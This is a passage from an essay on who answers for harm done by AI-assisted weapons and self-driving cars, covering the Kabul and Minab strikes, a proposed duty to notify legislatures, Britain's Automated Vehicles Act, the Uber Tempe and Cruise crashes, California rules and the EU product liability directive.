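On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The people directing the strike had watched the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for about eight hours and mistaken him for a terrorist with a bomb. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, said publicly that he was fully responsible. An Air Force inspector general then found errors and confirmation bias but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

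During the war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the public did not know whom, if anyone, it held responsible. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (2026). The targeting system reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

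The Minab strike was therefore AI-assisted, not autonomous. It resembles Sparrow's case of a pilot who fires at an icon that software has labelled as hostile. A person decides, but on information that other people and machines have selected, and each person involved can say that someone else is responsible.

If the Accountability Condition required a punishment for every wrongful death, wars fought by people would breach it constantly. If it required a public explanation, the Kunduz strike would largely meet it, but the Minab strike so far would not. The Kunduz, Minab and Kabul strikes all probably meet Sparrow's own version, because somebody was likely careless and could fairly have been blamed. The problem was that the army investigated itself and, in the Kabul case, did not treat a fatal mistake as an offence by anyone.

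This record matters when we weigh accountability against lives. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians, with somebody held accountable for only 10 of the deaths, and that autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 80, with nobody held accountable for any. Nobody would be accountable for 90 deaths if soldiers were used and 80 if the weapons were, so using the weapons would be better however much accountability is worth. Now suppose that somebody were held accountable for 40 of the soldiers' killings, leaving 60 for which nobody was. Using the weapons would still save 20 lives, but it would add 20 deaths for which nobody was accountable. Using soldiers would then be better if having nobody accountable for a death were worse than the death itself.

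The figures are invented, and three notorious strikes cannot provide real ones. But they suggest that an army with a poor record of accountability loses less accountability by using machines. This is an uncomfortable argument for the army to make, because it could have improved its record instead. A government can decide to prosecute more careless officers next year, but it cannot ensure that there will be a culprit when a well-tested machine does something terrible and everyone involved was careful.

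### Telling the legislature

One way to improve the record would be to make armies answer to someone outside them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a duty to notify legislatures about autonomous cyber weapons. It would cover offensive systems that can start an operation without a person approving it at the time and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising such a system, the government would have to tell a legislative committee with access to classified information what the system may target and what side effects the government foresees. The government would also have to confirm that officials have established who is deploying the system, under whose command, and whether the attack is proportionate.

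A government could easily meet such a duty by filing a form with nothing of substance in it. The committee would therefore have the power to question the officials who carried out the review in private. Officials can easily write that someone considered proportionality when no one did, but they would find it harder to keep up the pretence when a legislator asks what was considered. The committee would then publish its findings, except for anything that must stay secret.

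Malik and colleagues examined committees in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia and found that those of at most one country could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these committees access to secrets often bar them from looking at particular operations. Australia's committee may not review any past, current or proposed agency operation. Britain's may look into an operation only once it is over and the prime minister agrees that it is. The American intelligence committees are the exception, but only for operations that count as covert action and not as military activity.

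They scored the committees themselves, so they had a language model score the committees from the same laws in three runs. The model's scores matched theirs exactly in only 53 per cent of cases, but in all three runs the American committees were the only ones scored as clearly able to receive the notice.

American law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as one to kill or capture a particular person. It requires only a briefing every three months on offensive cyber operations. Malik and colleagues would instead require a report on each deployment. They suggest Canada as a model for other countries. A minister there can stop the parliamentary committee from reviewing a current operation, but must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends.

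The proposal covers only cyber weapons, but a similar duty could apply to autonomous aircraft. This would answer the practical case against waiting fairly well. Legislators would not have to be reachable when the weapon fires, so neither speed nor jamming is an objection, and a country could adopt the rule without waiting for its rivals. If everyone had been careful, there would still be no culprit in the case of the surrendering soldiers, but someone would have to explain the launch decision to people outside the army while the records still exist.

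Malik and colleagues concede that if the duty applied only after officials had made an internal finding about who commands the system, a government could evade it by never making one. They would therefore attach the duty to the authorisation itself. Even then, 72 hours is long enough for the weapon to strike before the committee hears of it, and a minister could postpone the questioning until the operation was over.

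## Self-driving cars and laws that name who answers for them

In many places, a company needs a government's permission before it puts driverless cars on the road, whereas an army approves its own weapons. The government can refuse unless somebody has agreed to answer for the cars. List proposed this kind of rule for AI in high-stakes settings, and Britain has since passed a similar law.

### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

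The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle to drive itself, with nobody watching the road, if it can do so to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is a tolerance level in Simpson and Müller's sense. It is stricter than a comparison with all drivers, some of whom are drunk, but still allows some crashes.

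Each authorised vehicle must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will probably be the manufacturer or software developer. This entity must keep the vehicle up to the standard, have a good reputation and sound finances, and be named in a public register. When a car travels with nobody able to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. Anyone who uses a driverless car on the road without this authorisation and oversight commits a crime, unless they had no reason to know either was missing. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the car kills someone. This comes very close to the Accountability Condition, because even a car that drives perfectly is illegal until some body has taken responsibility for it.

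Suppose a commuter answers her emails while her authorised car drives itself, and it runs a red light. Gong would hold her primarily responsible, because she chose to hand over control and benefited from doing so. But under the Act she is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. She loses this immunity if the car asks her to take over and she has not done so by the end of the warning period, or if she has tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it should not. She also commits an offence if she sets off in a car that any careful user would see was in a dangerous state.

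The company answers for the red light instead. The UK Parliament defined a "traffic infraction" as anything the vehicle does that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control and nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. Sparrow similarly compares his aircraft with a human pilot, but his comparison depends on the pilot's guilty mind. Because the Act leaves out the driver's state of mind, the transport secretary does not have to show that anyone at the company was careless. After a single infraction, the secretary can order the company to prevent similar ones, fine it, make it compensate road users for loss or even annoyance, or withdraw the authorisation.

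People at the company face prison mostly for offences involving information. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false safety information, or withholds information it has to provide, unless it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

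Since a company cannot go to prison, the government may require it to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information. She must consent, and if the company commits an information offence, she commits it too. This resembles the blank check that Champagne and Tonkens want a general to sign, but the nominated individual can avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. Punishing her for neglecting a job she accepted therefore does not make her a scapegoat.

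Inspectors will investigate the causes of crashes, but it is "no part of" their purpose to establish blame or liability. Compensation will come mainly from insurers, who will meet claims from other road users under a 2018 Act, as the law firm CMS explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The injured do not have to prove that anyone was negligent.

### What applies in Britain now

As of December 2026, no British car has an authorised self-driving entity. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister Simon Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in June that the government would submit the statement in 2027. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027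 as the expected date for the whole scheme.

A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses opened on 15 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, the scheme came into force without the section on civil sanctions for breaking its rules. In London, a company also needs the consent of the city's transport authority. The authority had not published its criteria when the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) appeared in October.

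Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in self-driving cars in London on 3 September, but they did not use the new scheme. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars have ordinary minicab licences. A licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. Uber had a similar arrangement for its test cars in Arizona.

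### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking down. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never correctly predicted her path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

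The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. They listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

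On most readings, this case meets the Accountability Condition. A court punished someone who was at fault, relatives received money, and the public got a detailed explanation. Yet many people think the outcome was unfair, because Vasquez had the least influence over how dangerous the test was. People who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and the company decided to have one person do this alone at night. The condition requires only that *someone* be accountable, so it gives no grounds to object when most of the blame falls on the most junior person involved. There may still be a partial gap in Da Silva's sense, because Vasquez was responsible for only some of what went wrong.

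Vasquez would not have faced this in an authorised car in Britain, because the user of such a car has no duty to watch the road and the company answers for the driving. Until the government authorises one, the drivers in Wayve's cars are in much the same legal position as Vasquez was.

### Cruise and the price of an incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, owned by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, braked but hit her too. It stopped, wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

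Cruise's staff played a video of the crash for California officials but did not tell them about the dragging. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that a bad internet connection had probably interrupted the video, and that the staff had relied on it to show what happened instead of explaining it themselves. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

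Cruise's chief executive resigned. The company agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a month after the criminal settlement.

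All three fines were for what Cruise failed to report. Nobody was convicted of dragging a woman along a street, although a human driver who hit someone, then drove on without checking where she was, might well have been. The engineers who programmed the car to pull over after a collision may have been careless in not making it check first. If so, this was an ordinary design failure rather than a gap created by the car's autonomy. But a false statement, which has an identifiable author and date, was much easier to punish than a flaw in a design that many people worked on. The British Act would produce a similar pattern because it sets long sentences for false safety information.

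The case also counts against the assumption that human drivers are easier to hold accountable. The driver who first hit the woman fled, while Cruise had a permit that could be taken away, a recording of the crash and enough money to pay her.

### Notices and permits in California

Until July 2026, a California police officer who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had no driver to ticket. An early version of the law that changed this would have sent manufacturers to traffic court. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, opposed that version. In *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024*, Jasperson (2024) objected on the council's behalf that traffic court penalties were designed for individuals. A court can suspend a driver's licence or take unpaid fines out of her wages, but it is unclear how to do either to a manufacturer. The council also thought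 court proceedings would be a slow way to tell a company its cars were dangerous. It withdrew its opposition when legislators took the courts out of the bill.

A driverless car can break a traffic rule while working as its designers intended, so the council's assumption that it breaks the law only when it malfunctions is doubtful. But a fault in one car's software is probably present in the whole fleet, which is a good reason to send the problem to an agency that can restrict the fleet.

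Officers in California may now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought someone might get hurt. The notices carry no fine, although newspapers and broadcasters called them tickets. Under the statute, Public.law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The department can act on the notices, and KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that a company can eventually lose its permit for repeated or severe violations.

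California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to prove, before it gets a permit, that it can pay compensation for deaths, injuries and property damage. Each car must also record its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. The manufacturer must keep the data for three years, and the DMV can demand it along with camera footage. This is a modest version of the "ethical black box" that List recommends, and it might have shortened the argument over what Cruise showed to whom.

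The DMV has already used its power to restrict a fleet. From 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the two incidents behind the order. Three of the cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site. Before its cars can return to the freeways, the company must show that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. It has also restricted its freeway service in other states. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service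 and driverless testing.

The restriction on Waymo applies to every copy of the software at once, which no regulator could achieve with human drivers. If three people drove into a construction zone, the police could fine them, but the fines would not teach anyone else to recognise the barriers. The restriction also applies before anyone has died, and the department did not have to decide who at the company was to blame. It may well be a better deterrent than prosecution, but it does not compensate an injured person, who would still have to sue or settle.

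### The European directive on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with the injured person's claim for compensation. It covers only products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, so the 1985 directive still applied at the start of that month. Both directives make producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence.

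The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it is sold. This removes part of the excuse that Matthias gives the programmer in his example of a Mars vehicle that teaches itself. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise later from software still under its control.

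A pedestrian who sues must normally prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which is hard if only the manufacturer understands the software. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the pedestrian shows that a defect was likely.

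One defence applies in the kind of case where philosophers have located the responsibility gap. A manufacturer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. Someone injured by a car that does something unforeseeable may therefore lose her claim against its manufacturer, though she can often still claim on the vehicle's compulsory insurance.

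Unlike the British Act, the directive does not make anyone's liability a condition for putting a car on the road. It only decides who pays afterwards. The three laws therefore provide different kinds of accountability, to different people:

| | Britain, once the Act applies in full | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | To the government and its inspectors | To the DMV | To a claimant, if a court orders disclosure |
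| Compensation | To victims, mainly from insurers | To victims who sue or settle | To victims of a defective product |
| Regulatory sanction | Fines, orders and loss of authorisation | Restriction or loss of a permit | None |
| Criminal punishment | For false safety information, unauthorised use or use in an obviously dangerous state | Only under general criminal law | None |

### A death with nobody to prosecute

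Suppose in 2028 an authorised car in Leeds misreads a temporary traffic light and kills a cyclist. The company tested the car properly and told the government everything it knew. The insurer pays the cyclist's family, and the transport secretary may fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The woman in the driving seat is immune from prosecution, and nobody at the company has committed a crime. If she had been driving and missed the light through a moment's inattention, she could have been jailed for up to five years for causing death by careless driving.

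It is right that no one goes to prison here, because no one was careless. But suppose an engineer had skipped one of the tests with temporary lights because he was in a hurry. Under English law, a person is guilty of manslaughter by negligence only if the negligence was gross, and a company is guilty only if the way its senior managers ran it was a substantial part of a gross failure. General health and safety law might allow a fine. Otherwise the engineer's ordinary carelessness is not a crime, even though the same degree of carelessness at the wheel would be, and his mistake affects every car that runs the software.

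Parliament could close this gap by creating an offence of causing death by careless engineering, but fines that require no proof of fault will probably prevent more deaths, if they are large enough to matter to the company. Prosecutors of the new offence would face the problem of many hands in nearly every trial, and engineers who feared prison might hide their mistakes, as Toyota's workers once did. Fines put pressure on the company whether or not anyone can identify the engineer at fault.

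These laws do not satisfy a condition that requires someone to blame. If a careful company's cars meet the required standard, most of the deaths they cause may be nobody's fault, and Britain intends to allow the cars anyway. Instead of a culprit, it requires a solvent body that must explain failures, correct them and pay for them. That meets List's version of the condition and the modest requirement that people who impose a danger must arrange to compensate those they injure. California has a weaker version of the same rule. Sparrow need not object, because he wrote about machines sent to kill people in war.

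The British scheme has a weakness even by this lower standard, because the company owes its explanation to the government and not to the cyclist's family. The family could question witnesses at an inquest, and the transport secretary might order the company to do something for them beyond paying. But the Act itself gives them no right to hear from the company why its car went through the light. Parliament could add that right without requiring anyone to be found guilty.
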